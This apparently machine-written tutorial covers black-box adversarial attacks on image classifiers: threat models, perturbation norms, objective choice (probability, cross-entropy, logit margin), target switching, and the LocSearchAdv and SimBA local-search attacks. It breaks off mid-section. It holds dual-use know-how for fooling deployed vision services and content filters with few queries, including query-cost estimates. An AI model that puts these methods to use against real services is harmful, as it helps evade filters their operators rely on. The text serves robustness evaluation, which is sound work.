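# Black-box adversarial attacks: choosing the objective, and searching by local search or gradient estimation

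## What the attacker can change and what the classifier reveals

A black-box adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker can send inputs to the classifier and read the replies, but cannot look inside it. The target is usually an image classifier, and the change is usually faint noise that a person would overlook. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples for spam filters back to 2004. About a decade later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks have the same weakness.

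Some attackers want to get a forbidden picture past a filter. An evaluator runs the same attack because searching for failures directly gives a measurement that ordinary testing cannot. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

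### From pixels to probabilities

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour picture has three (red, green and blue). The network passes the list through layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A last function, softmax, turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that class i, with logit zᵢ, gets

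pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

For example, a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might give a photograph of a cat logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The label is the class with the highest probability, "cat". If a faint change to the pixels moves the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the probabilities become 0.405, 0.495 and 0.100, and the label changes to "dog".

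Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave every probability unchanged. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so an attacker who sees the probabilities can recover that difference by taking logarithms, as far as rounding in the reply allows. This affects the choice of objective, which is the number the attack computes from the reply and tries to reduce.

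An untargeted attack on the cat photograph succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance, such as "fox". This is harder here because the fox logit starts 2 below the cat's and must also overtake the dog's. Evaluators normally attack only images that the classifier already labels correctly, since the others would count as successes without any change. The success rate is the share of the attacked images on which the attack works.

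### How small is a small change?

Most papers measure the size of the change with one of three norms. Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the attacker brightens the first by 0.3 and darkens the third by 0.4. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels, so it is 2. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, 0.4. If the attacker instead brightens all four pixels by 0.1, ℓ0 rises to 4 while ℓ2 falls to 0.2 and ℓ∞ to 0.1, so which change is smaller depends on the norm.

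Attacks on colour images differ in how they compute the ℓ0 norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, but some other attacks count each value separately. An ℓ0 figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

Budgets also don't carry over from one norm to another. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tests classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and, separately, an ℓ2 limit of 3. A 224×224 colour image, a common input size, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Changing every number by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, about twice the ℓ2 limit.

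None of these norms matches human vision well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues call norm limits a poor match for real threats but still defend them, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This is an unproven judgement, and a model that passes the test may still fail on, for example, rotated images or road signs with stickers on them.

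After choosing a norm, an evaluator can measure robustness in two ways. The first is to fix a perturbation budget ε, check whether each image has an adversarial example within that distance, and report the success rate. The second is to find the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example and report the average or median. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in the second way.

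In principle, answering the second question would also answer the first. If the nearest adversarial example lies at distance d*, an attack with distance budget ε can succeed exactly when d* ≤ ε, so knowing d* for every test image would give the best possible success rate at every budget. In practice d* is unknown, because the adversarial example an attack finds can seldom be proven to be the nearest, and its distance is only an upper bound on d*. An attack with a fixed distance budget can also stop querying at the first wrong label, while a search for the smallest change continues after it.

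### What comes back

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model. The great advantage of this is that the attacker can compute the gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network. The gradient is the list of rates at which the objective changes with each input number. A black-box attacker can only send queries, getting one answer for each input. NIST places a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its weights.

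How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the classifier returns. In the score-based setting, it returns a probability or score for every class or only for the top k classes. In the decision-based setting, it returns only the top label. In the cat example, if a trial change lowers the cat probability from 0.665 to 0.660, an attacker who sees scores learns that the change helped a little, while one who sees only labels gets "cat" both times and learns almost nothing. Top-k scores can also omit information the attacker needs. If the classifier returns only the top class and its probability, an attacker aiming for "fox" sees the cat probability fall but cannot tell whether the probability of fox or dog has risen.

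Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, matched these cases to services of the time. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for some top classes, which did not sum to one, and Google Photos attached labels without scores. The paper also gives an early measurement of how many more queries an attack needs when the classifier reveals less. All the attacks were targeted, on one ImageNet classifier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with probabilities for all classes, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The success rate fell from 99.2% with all the probabilities to 90% with only the top label.

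Both counts have since fallen, but the gap between them remains. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, reports dozens of queries for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for decision-based ones.

The reply is only part of what an attacker may know. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks and sorts them along four dimensions. The first two are whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, and whether the reply contains a label, the top-k scores or the full list of scores. The other two are how far the attacker's own data overlaps with the target's training data (not at all, partly or completely), and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. Ready-made models from the internet form a side category, because they can stand in for data the attacker never had.

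Sorting attacks by what the attacker knows matters because attacks that assume different knowledge are often compared in the same table. One published attack beat a random-search attack, but it used surrogate models and the random search did not. The attacker has full access to these surrogates and uses them to guess how the target behaves. Suya and colleagues gave the random search the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of. They first built adversarial examples on the surrogates, then ran a full search only on the images where those examples failed against the target. This reduced the random search's average from 2,317 queries to 117, compared with 1,242 for the published surrogate-based attack.

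They also found that only one attack in the survey was designed for the top-k setting, although that is what many commercial services offer. When they built a stronger one, it mostly did worse than an existing attack that uses only the label. Extra information cannot make the problem harder, since an attacker can always ignore it, so the shortfall must come from the methods. A success rate from the top-k setting is therefore an unreliable guide to how safe such a service is.

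### Why query a model you own?

An evaluator usually has the weights and could compute exact gradients. The main reason to run a query attack as well is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are misleading or vanish although adversarial inputs exist nearby. A white-box attack that follows those gradients fails, which makes the model look robust, but an attack that doesn't use the internal gradients can still succeed. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a diagnostic. The white-box attack has more information and should do better, so if it does worse, that is strong evidence of masking.

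Croce and Hein's test suite combines three white-box attacks with one query attack limited to 5,000 queries per image. One defended model classified 79.28% of its test images correctly before the attacks. The best white-box attack lowered its accuracy to 32.34%, and another white-box attack did not fool it on a single image. The query attack lowered it to 20.44%. On most of the other models for the same dataset, the query attack was weaker than the best white-box attack, often by several percentage points, so it serves as a check on white-box attacks but does not replace them.

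There are also practical reasons to use black-box attacks. Some classifiers contain steps that have no gradient, and a company that will offer its model only through an online interface may want to know how a customer could attack it.

### The search

All of this fits into one problem. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one, f(x′) for the classifier's reply and L for the objective. The attacker wants to

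minimise L(f(x′)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and every entry of x′ between 0 and 1,

using at most Q queries, where p names the norm and Q is the query budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) has a definition of this kind, with an objective that drops below zero exactly when the true class loses its lead. If it is still above zero when the queries run out, the attack has failed. The limits on x′ are easy to enforce in the ℓ∞ case, where each number has its own interval: with ε = 0.05, a pixel at 0.02 may go anywhere from 0 to 0.07. For decision-based attacks Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, turn the problem round, minimising the distance and making the wrong label the constraint, because a bare label gives no number to push down.

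Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, name two common ways of minimising the objective, random search and gradient estimation. Both are easiest to see on an image with two pixels. Each version of the image is a point on a map, with one pixel's value increasing to the east and the other's to the north. The objective is the altitude, and the label is wrong wherever the altitude is below zero. The perturbation budget confines the attacker to a region around the starting point, a square for ℓ∞ and a disc for ℓ2. The attacker can't see the terrain and learns the altitude at only one point per query. Suppose the altitude is 0.10 at the starting point and, unknown to the attacker, rises by 0.3 per unit to the east and falls by 0.6 per unit to the north.

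Local search tries a move and keeps it if it helps. Random search is local search with randomly chosen moves. A step of 0.1 to the east raises the altitude to 0.13, so the attacker rejects it. A step of 0.1 to the north lowers the altitude to 0.04, so the attacker keeps it. Another step north reaches −0.02, where the classifier gives the wrong label. The search took four queries, including one at the starting point. The attacker didn't need to estimate the slope, only to check whether each move lowered the altitude.

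Gradient estimation uses its first queries to find the slope. From the starting point, the attacker probes 0.01 to the east and reads 0.103, then 0.01 to the north and reads 0.094. Dividing each change from the starting value by 0.01 gives slopes of 0.3 and −0.6, so the steepest descent is mostly north and a little west. A step of 0.1 in that direction reaches 0.033, and a second reaches −0.034. This route took five queries and reached a slightly lower value.

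For an image with two pixels, local search and gradient estimation work about equally well. For an image with 150,528 numbers, estimating the gradient by probing each number separately takes 150,529 queries before the attacker can take a single step. Local search also struggles with this many numbers. A tiny step in a random direction lowers the objective about half the time, but the slope in that direction is on average only about 0.2% as steep as in the best direction.

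Outsiders can seldom make that many queries; Suya and colleagues list rate limits, fees and the risk of arousing suspicion as obstacles. Ilyas and colleagues report that one commercial image filter charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so that single slope estimate would cost about $355. An evaluator who owns the model is limited by computing time instead. Making 5,000 queries on each of 1,000 images takes five million runs of the network, yet provides only about one query for every thirty numbers in an image.

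## Choosing the number to minimise

Nearly all score-based attacks use one of three objectives: the true-class probability, the cross-entropy or the logit margin. Any of them can lead to an adversarial example, but they sometimes give different answers as to which of two failed attempts came closer. In one recent experiment, replacing the cross-entropy with the margin raised an attack's success rate from 85.0% to 98.7%.

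### Three objectives and their targeted forms

The simplest number to minimise is p_y, the probability the model gives the correct class y. The attacker lowers p_y until some other class has a higher probability. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, used this objective for an early local-search attack. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used it for SimBA, which adds or subtracts one pattern at a time and keeps each change that lowers p_y. In a targeted attack towards class t, the attacker raises p_t by minimising −p_t.

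Engineers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy, which for one image equals −log p_y, using the natural logarithm. An untargeted attacker wants to raise this loss, and so minimises log p_y. A targeted attacker minimises −log p_t, which would be the classifier's loss if t were the right answer.

The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k. For a targeted attack, it is the largest logit among the classes other than the target t, minus the target's logit, or max_{k≠t} z_k − z_t.

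For the cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the objectives have these values:

| Objective | Untargeted form | Value | Targeted form | Value for "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p_y | 0.665 | −p_t | −0.090 |
| Cross-entropy | log p_y | −0.408 | −log p_t | 2.408 |
| Logit margin | z_y − max z_k | 1.0 | max z_k − z_t | 2.0 |

The faint change that made the classifier label the image "dog" lowers p_y to 0.405, log p_y to −0.903 and the margin to −0.2. Only the margin shows that the attack succeeded, because it is below zero. A true-class probability of 0.405 can occur whether the label is right or wrong.

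Zheng and colleagues use the margin in their general formula for score-based attacks and set its minimum to zero, so the search stops at the first wrong label. Other attacks set the minimum to −κ, so with a positive κ the search continues until the wrong class leads by κ. According to *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019), κ is usually zero.

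### What the logarithm changes

A local search that keeps a change to the image only when the objective falls will accept and reject the same changes whether it minimises the probability p_y or log p_y, which is the negative of the cross-entropy. The logarithm always rises when its argument rises, so a change lowers log p_y exactly when it lowers p_y.

Their gradients also point the same way. By the chain rule,

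∇ log p = ∇p / p, and therefore ∇p = p ∇ log p.

Since p_y is positive, the two gradients differ only in length. The length affects an attack that multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size, but not one that rescales the gradient or uses only its signs. The attack in *Practical Black-box Attacks on DNNs using efficient queries* estimates the slopes of p_y from queries, divides them by p_y to get the slopes of the cross-entropy, and then keeps only their signs, so the division doesn't change the resulting image.

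The gradients of p_y and log p_y both shrink when the classifier is very confident in the true class. If the true logit changes while the others stay fixed, p_y changes at the rate p_y(1 − p_y) and log p_y at the rate 1 − p_y. At p_y = 0.5 these rates are 0.25 and 0.5, but at p_y = 0.9999 both are about 0.0001. This is called saturation, and taking the logarithm does not prevent it. The margin changes at a rate of 1 however confident the classifier is.

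A targeted attack starts with the target's probability, p_t, near 0, where the logarithm does help. If p_t is 0.0001, raising the target's logit increases p_t at a rate of about 0.0001, but log p_t at a rate of nearly 1.

Saturation can stall a local search because computers store numbers with limited precision. The search depends only on whether the objective fell, and in exact arithmetic even a tiny fall would be detectable. In the common 32-bit format, however, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the true class leads a single rival by more than about 17 logits, and small improvements then leave it unchanged. The rival's probability, about 0.00000003 at that point, keeps its full precision because the format stores numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near one. The attacker can therefore still detect small improvements if the reply includes the rival's probability.

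### Recovering the margin from probabilities

Differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits, so probabilities are enough to compute the margin:

log p_y − log p_k = z_y − z_k.

For the cat photograph, log 0.665 − log 0.245 is 1.0, the same margin as the logits give. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes a gradient-estimation attack that gets its logit differences this way. *You Only Query Once* (2021) gets the same result by subtracting one cross-entropy from another, and *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) describes the margin as the sum of a targeted and an untargeted cross-entropy.

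This identity lets an attacker who receives unrounded probabilities for all classes compute the margin from each reply, without extra queries. It therefore contradicts the claim in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) that the margin requires the actual logits at every step. The paper uses that claim to argue that switching to the margin could not replace its own method for improving attacks that minimise p_y or log p_y. That method also needs a score at every step, the probability of the class it targets.

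The statement is closer to the truth when the reply is incomplete. Suppose a service rounds probabilities to four decimals. A rival listed at 0.0001 may have any probability from 0.00005 to 0.00015. The upper end is three times the lower, so the margin is uncertain by log 3, or about 1.1. A rival below 0.00005 appears as zero, which has no logarithm. The true-class probability can still be informative in that case. On ImageNet, for example, 999 rivals at 0.00004 each would all appear as zero while p_y was 0.96. An attacker could lower p_y until a rival is listed above zero, then switch to the margin.

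Top-k replies cause less trouble, at least for untargeted attacks. Until the attack succeeds, the true class ranks first and the highest-scoring other class ranks second, so the top two scores are enough to compute the margin. A targeted attack also needs the target's score, which is missing whenever the target is not among the top k.

### When a lower probability means a worse image

A ten-class classifier might produce the following logits for two altered versions of the same image. In candidate A, the true class has a logit of 2.0, one rival has 1.9 and the other eight have −2. In candidate B, the true class has 2.0 and all nine rivals have 1.0.

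| Candidate | True-class probability | Strongest rival's probability | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.487 | 0.441 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.232 | 0.085 | 1.0 |

An attack that minimises p_y, or equivalently log p_y, keeps B, even though A needs only a small change to be misclassified. In B, every wrong class is still a full logit below the correct one, but p_y is lower because nine moderately likely wrong classes together take more probability than the one strong wrong class does in A.

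The possible size of this error depends on the number of classes. With K classes and a true-class probability p, the margin m must satisfy

log(p / (1 − p)) ≤ m ≤ log(p / (1 − p)) + log(K − 1).

The lower limit applies when one rival holds all the remaining probability, and the upper limit when all the rivals share it equally, as in B. With two classes the limits coincide, so probability and margin rank images in the same order. For a given true-class probability, the margin can vary by up to 2.2 with ten classes and by up to 6.9 with ImageNet's thousand. An ImageNet classifier can in principle still predict the right label when the true-class probability is barely above 0.001.

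The classifier's confidence also affects which image has the lowest true-class probability, p_y. Multiplying every logit in the example by ten leaves the labels unchanged, but p_y becomes 0.731 for A and 0.9996 for B, so minimising it now selects A. When a classifier is very confident, the strongest rival class accounts for almost all the remaining probability, so p_y ranks images in nearly the same order as the margin. However, p_y also saturates, meaning that it barely changes when the logits change. The margin does not saturate, and multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes which image has the smaller margin.

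### Pushing the true label out of the top k

Candidate B is the better image if the attacker wants more than a wrong top label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call an image k-misclassified if its true label is not among the classifier's k most probable classes. Ordinary misclassification is the case k = 1. Larger values of k matter because researchers often count an answer as correct if the true label is among the top few classes.

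Their attack minimises p_y for every k, and only the stopping rule changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error after the attack was 97.89% for k = 1, 80.81% for k = 2, 70.23% for k = 3 and 60.00% for k = 4. These figures include images that the network got wrong without any attack, which made up 16.54% of the test set at k = 1 and 1.84% at k = 4. If those images stayed wrong, the attack succeeded on about 97% of the others at k = 1 and 59% at k = 4. The share of pixels altered in successfully attacked images rose from 3.24% at k = 1 to 7.27% at k = 4.

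A margin for this goal subtracts the k-th highest rival logit from the true logit, so it falls below zero exactly when k rivals have overtaken the true class. For k = 4, it is 4.0 in candidate A, where the fourth-strongest rival is far behind, and 1.0 in candidate B. Minimising p_y therefore correctly picks candidate B. It is a reasonable objective for large k, when the attacker wants many rivals to rise together, but a poor one when a single rival is enough.

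### Class drift

Tariolle and Yger argue that the problem with p_y grows during an attack. Lowering p_y frees probability without directing it to any particular class. This can lead to what they call class drift, where the image approaches one wrong class and then moves towards another, wasting the queries spent on the first.

Their remedy, opportunistic target selection, starts with an ordinary untargeted attack. After a few steps, it picks the wrong class with the highest probability and switches to a targeted attack on that class for the rest of the run. If that class were the leading rival in both candidates A and B, the attack would now choose A, because the class has a probability of 0.441 in A and 0.085 in B.

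They tested the idea on five ImageNet classifiers with 100 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and three attacks. One was SimBA. Another was Square Attack, a random search by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, that recolours random squares of the image. It normally minimises the margin, but Tariolle and Yger gave it the cross-entropy to expose any drift. SimBA and Square Attack had 10,000 steps per image. The third attack, Bandits, estimates gradients and had 5,000 steps. The success rates for SimBA and Square Attack were:

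| Classifier | SimBA | SimBA with switch | Square Attack, cross-entropy | Square Attack, cross-entropy with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 81% | 94% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 43% to 70% comes from only one classifier. On the other four, SimBA gained between one and six percentage points, and Square Attack already had no failures before the switch. Averaged over all five classifiers, with each failure counted as 10,000 steps, switching objectives saved 29.5% of the steps for Square Attack and 4.8% for SimBA.

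For comparison, the experiment included an "oracle" attack that from the start targeted the class the ordinary attack would eventually reach. On ResNet-50, the oracle attack succeeded on 70% of images with SimBA and 95% with Square Attack, so switching early worked about as well as knowing that class in advance.

Switching did not help Bandits, whose success rate over all five classifiers was 37% without it, 34% with it and 35% with the oracle's target. Tariolle and Yger think this is because gradient estimation already gives the attack a consistent direction. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and the attack failed on most images in all three cases.

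Targeting a random wrong class on ResNet-50 reduced success to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, far below the results with no target. Targeting the unaltered image's runner-up class from the start worked nearly as well as waiting to choose a target, with success rates of 79% against 80% for SimBA and 96% either way for Square Attack. Waiting only five steps raised Square Attack's success to 99%. SimBA's small steps left the original runner-up in place in every run, so waiting provided no new information about which class to target. Square Attack's large squares changed the ranking of the classes more often.

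Tariolle and Yger also compared SimBA's changes on ResNet-50 with those made by a targeted attack on the oracle's class. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.17 for ordinary SimBA and 0.87 for SimBA with switching. This fits their account of drift but adds little support for it, because two attacks that often target the same class should produce similar changes.

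#### Switching targets or switching to the margin

If drift is the problem, the margin should solve it without any switching, because it already follows the strongest rival. Tariolle and Yger ran this comparison with Square Attack on ResNet-50, this time with up to 15,000 steps:

| Objective | Success rate | Mean steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Cross-entropy with switch | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
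| Cross-entropy with oracle target | 99.0% | 1,865 | 640 |
| Margin | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |
| Margin with switch | 98.7% | 1,583 | 396 |

Minimising the margin matched the switching method's success rate in fewer steps, and adding a switch to it brought no improvement. The low median for plain cross-entropy is misleading because it excludes the hard images on which the attack failed.

The gap between 98.0% and 98.7% is not meaningful. The margin runs probably covered fewer than 100 images, since a rate of 98.7% cannot come from 100 images but could come from 74 successes out of 75, and the paper's significance test for the margin has 74 pairs. This difference in the number of images cannot explain the 13-point gap between plain cross-entropy and the other objectives.

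Andriushchenko and colleagues provide some support from a larger sample. Their attack minimised the margin and failed on only 0.3% of the images it attacked on a ResNet-50, with half the perturbation budget and 10,000 queries. The two networks may have been trained differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Tariolle and Yger say that SimBA needs their method because it works on raw probabilities, but a few lines of code would let it minimise a difference of log-probabilities instead. No one has tested that version, so the 27-point gain shows that SimBA's usual objective is poor on this classifier, but not that switching targets is the best replacement.

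Switching did not help either attack against two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers (models trained on adversarial examples). On 50 images, SimBA succeeded 22–28% of the time and Square Attack 56–70%, with no significant difference between ordinary, switching and oracle runs. On the robust ResNet-50, attacks on most images either succeeded within 100 steps or had still failed when the run ended. Only nine or ten images fell in between, and a better direction could save queries only on those. Switching is therefore unlikely to help much in tests of robust models.

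The main experiment used one random seed, although a repeat on ResNet-50 with five seeds found a significant benefit each time. All the results come from ImageNet and ℓ∞ budgets. Tariolle and Yger expect less drift with fewer classes. This is consistent with the formula above, since the largest possible error in judging the margin from p_y is much smaller with ten classes than with a thousand.

### Earlier comparisons and the targeted case

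The margin's popularity goes back to white-box attacks. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives, using exact gradients to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that produced a chosen label. In one version of the test, on handwritten digits with random targets, both the logit margin and the cross-entropy always succeeded, but the margin needed an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for the cross-entropy. A margin computed from probabilities instead of logits succeeded only 44% of the time, and an objective based on the target's probability alone succeeded 55% of the time.

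They attributed this to saturation. The attack minimised the distance plus a constant times the objective. Near the original image the gradient of a probability is tiny, so the constant had to be very large to compensate. Closer to the boundary the gradient grew by a factor of hundreds of thousands, and the same constant then made the attack move sharply towards the target, with the distance term having little effect. A black-box attack with a fixed perturbation budget has no such constant to tune, so these results are weaker evidence for that kind of attack than they may seem.

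Later work is less uniform. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* proposes a probability margin for white-box attacks, arguing that each probability depends on all the logits and so provides more directions of attack. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that cross-entropy and the margin perform similarly in an attack that builds its images on surrogate models. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) finds that cross-entropy cannot push an adversarial example's logits beyond a certain limit, while an objective based on logits can. This limit matters mainly to attackers who want the model to be confident in its wrong answer, since others can stop at the first wrong label.

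For targeted attacks, the ranking may reverse. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried the targeted margin in Square Attack and found that it used queries inefficiently, especially on ImageNet, so they switched to the cross-entropy of the target class, −log p_t. They give no figures for the comparison. They suspect the margin is inefficient because the target's strongest competitor keeps changing, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out.

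Another, simpler reason to expect trouble with the margin is that the target must overtake every other class. Suppose the target has a logit of 0 and two competitors have logits of 3. Lowering one competitor to 2 is progress, but the margin stays at 3 because of the other, so a local search on the margin rejects the change. A search on the target's cross-entropy would keep it, because the cross-entropy falls from 3.72 to 3.35. With a thousand classes, near-ties like this could be common.

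### Which objective for which reply

For an untargeted attack on a classifier that returns logits or full probabilities, the margin is the best default. *Dashed Line Defense* calls it the typical choice for score-based attacks, and no experiment above found it clearly worse than cross-entropy for untargeted attacks. For a targeted attack, the cross-entropy of the target is the safer choice, though there is less evidence for this.

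| What the classifier returns | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, or unrounded probabilities for all classes | Logit margin | −log p_t |
| Rounded probabilities for all classes | p_y until a rival is visible, then the margin | −log p_t once the target is visible |
| Scores for the top k classes, k at least 2 | Margin between the first two | −log p_t while the target is in the list |
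| The top class and its score | p_y | No direct objective until the target leads |
| Labels without scores | No score to minimise | No score to minimise |

Commercial services don't always fit these rows. Several of Google Cloud Vision's labels can apply to the same picture, so there may be no single true class. Guo and colleagues defined success as removing the original top three labels, and minimised the highest score among those three. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries. For one picture of camera equipment, the attack changed the top label from "Camera Accessory" at 87% to "Weapon" at 94%. "Weapon" was already on the original list at 53%. The objective didn't restrict which labels replaced the top three, so one that already had a fairly high score could take over.

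Some models return an ordered list of labels without scores. Ilyas and colleagues point out that such a list still gives the attacker more information than a single label, because a label can move up or down the list before reaching the top.

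## Local search: try a change and keep it if it helps

Local-search attacks differ mainly in the changes they try, which range from single pixels to large blocks of colour.

### Probing single pixels

LocSearchAdv, the early attack by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, minimises the true-class probability. It works in rounds:

1. Choose candidate pixels. In the first round, these are a random 10% of the image.
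2. Probe each candidate separately: set the pixel to a strong value, query the classifier, note the true-class probability and restore the pixel.
3. Pick the t pixels whose probes lowered the probability most. Change all t together, by a milder amount, and query the result.
4. If the label is still correct, start the next round with new candidates: every pixel within d rows and d columns of the ones just changed.

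A probe may use a value that no real image could contain, whereas the lasting change multiplies the pixel's values by 1.5 and wraps any result outside the permitted range around to the other end. If the range runs from −1 to 1, 0.4 becomes 0.6, while 0.8 becomes 1.2 and wraps around to −0.8. The attack never checks whether the t changes together lowered the probability, so it can move to a worse image.

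The paper's pseudocode for LocSearchAdv sorts the probed images in the wrong order. It ranks them from the highest true-class probability to the lowest and takes the first t, which would select the least useful pixels. The text makes clear that the attack should select the pixels that decrease this probability most. A later version by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, has the same error, and for targeted attacks it wrongly sorts the target's probability from lowest to highest.

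The experiments used up to 150 rounds, with t = 5 and d = 5. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the first round takes about 5,000 probes. The paper counts 2d × 2d = 100 pixels in each square, or 500 candidates in each later round. The worst case is therefore

5,017 + 149 × 500 + 150 ≈ 79,700 queries,

where the final 150 are the checks at the end of each round. The squares in the pseudocode are really 11 pixels wide, which would raise the total to about 95,000, although overlaps between squares reduce it. The later version says that the number of changed pixels bounds the average number of queries, but this can't be right. On CIFAR-10, the first round alone probes about 102 pixels, while the average successful attack changed about 38.

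On one CIFAR-10 network, LocSearchAdv raised the error from 11.65% to 97.63% while changing 3.75% of the pixels. On VGG-19, an ImageNet network, it raised the error from 46.40% to 72.07%. The fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack, reached 85.05% on the same network. It computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. On three smaller ImageNet networks, LocSearchAdv beat the fast gradient sign method by 3.5 to 8.1 percentage points.

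This comparison is weak evidence of how the attack would compare with a good white-box attack. The two methods had different budgets, since one changed a few pixels a lot and the other changed every pixel by an amount the experimenters chose. A single gradient step is also a weak attack. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) reports that twenty gradient steps against another ImageNet classifier fooled it on 99.9% of images. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the fast gradient sign method produced no adversarial images, which suggests a problem with the gradients rather than a strong black-box attack. The results matter historically because they showed that an attacker could do a lot of damage with output probabilities alone.

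Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan say that each round computes an "implicit approximation to the gradient". To test this, they compared the chosen pixels with a saliency map, which ranks pixels by the size of the true gradient. The top 10% of the map contained 23% of the chosen pixels, compared with an expected 10% for a random choice. This modest overlap is unsurprising because the probes are large, the image changes between rounds, and the attack searches only near pixels it has already altered.

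### SimBA: one direction at a time

SimBA, by Guo and colleagues, drops the ranking and accepts any change that helps. The attacker prepares a list of directions that all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, known as an orthonormal set. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The attack then repeats one short routine:

- Pick a direction q at random and cross it off the list.
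- Add αq to the image, where α is a fixed step size. Keep the change if the true-class probability falls.
- Otherwise subtract αq instead, and keep that if the probability falls.
- If neither helps, leave the image as it was.

Testing a direction takes one query if adding the step works and two if it doesn't, and the reported average was between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per direction. On an ImageNet test image, one sign or the other lowered the probability in 73% of the sampled pixel directions. In the other 27%, the attack would use two queries without lowering it.

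Because the directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem gives a limit on the total change. After T directions, the change δ satisfies

‖δ‖₂² = a₁² + a₂² + … + a_T² ≤ Tα²,

where each a is α, −α or 0. The ℓ2 distance is therefore at most α√T. With the step size of 0.2 used in the experiments, an ℓ2 budget of 5 allows 625 accepted steps. Halving the step size allows four times as many. If each step lowers the objective in proportion to its length, the attack can then go twice as far down within the same perturbation budget, but needs about four times the queries. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) repeats this bound and still treats SimBA as a strong baseline.

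The same property prevents SimBA from correcting its mistakes. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the true-class probability early on, but after several hundred other changes the image would be better with the pixel darkened. SimBA won't try that direction again, and no combination of the remaining directions can reverse the change because they are all perpendicular to it. Andriushchenko and colleagues say SimBA can waste queries for this reason and because its steps are small.

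### Searching the corners of the budget

An attack that alters one pixel at a time uses little of an ℓ∞ budget. Moon and colleagues instead change every number by the full amount from the start and search only for the best signs. Their reasoning is that the objective is roughly linear close to the original image:

L(x′) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · (x′ − x).

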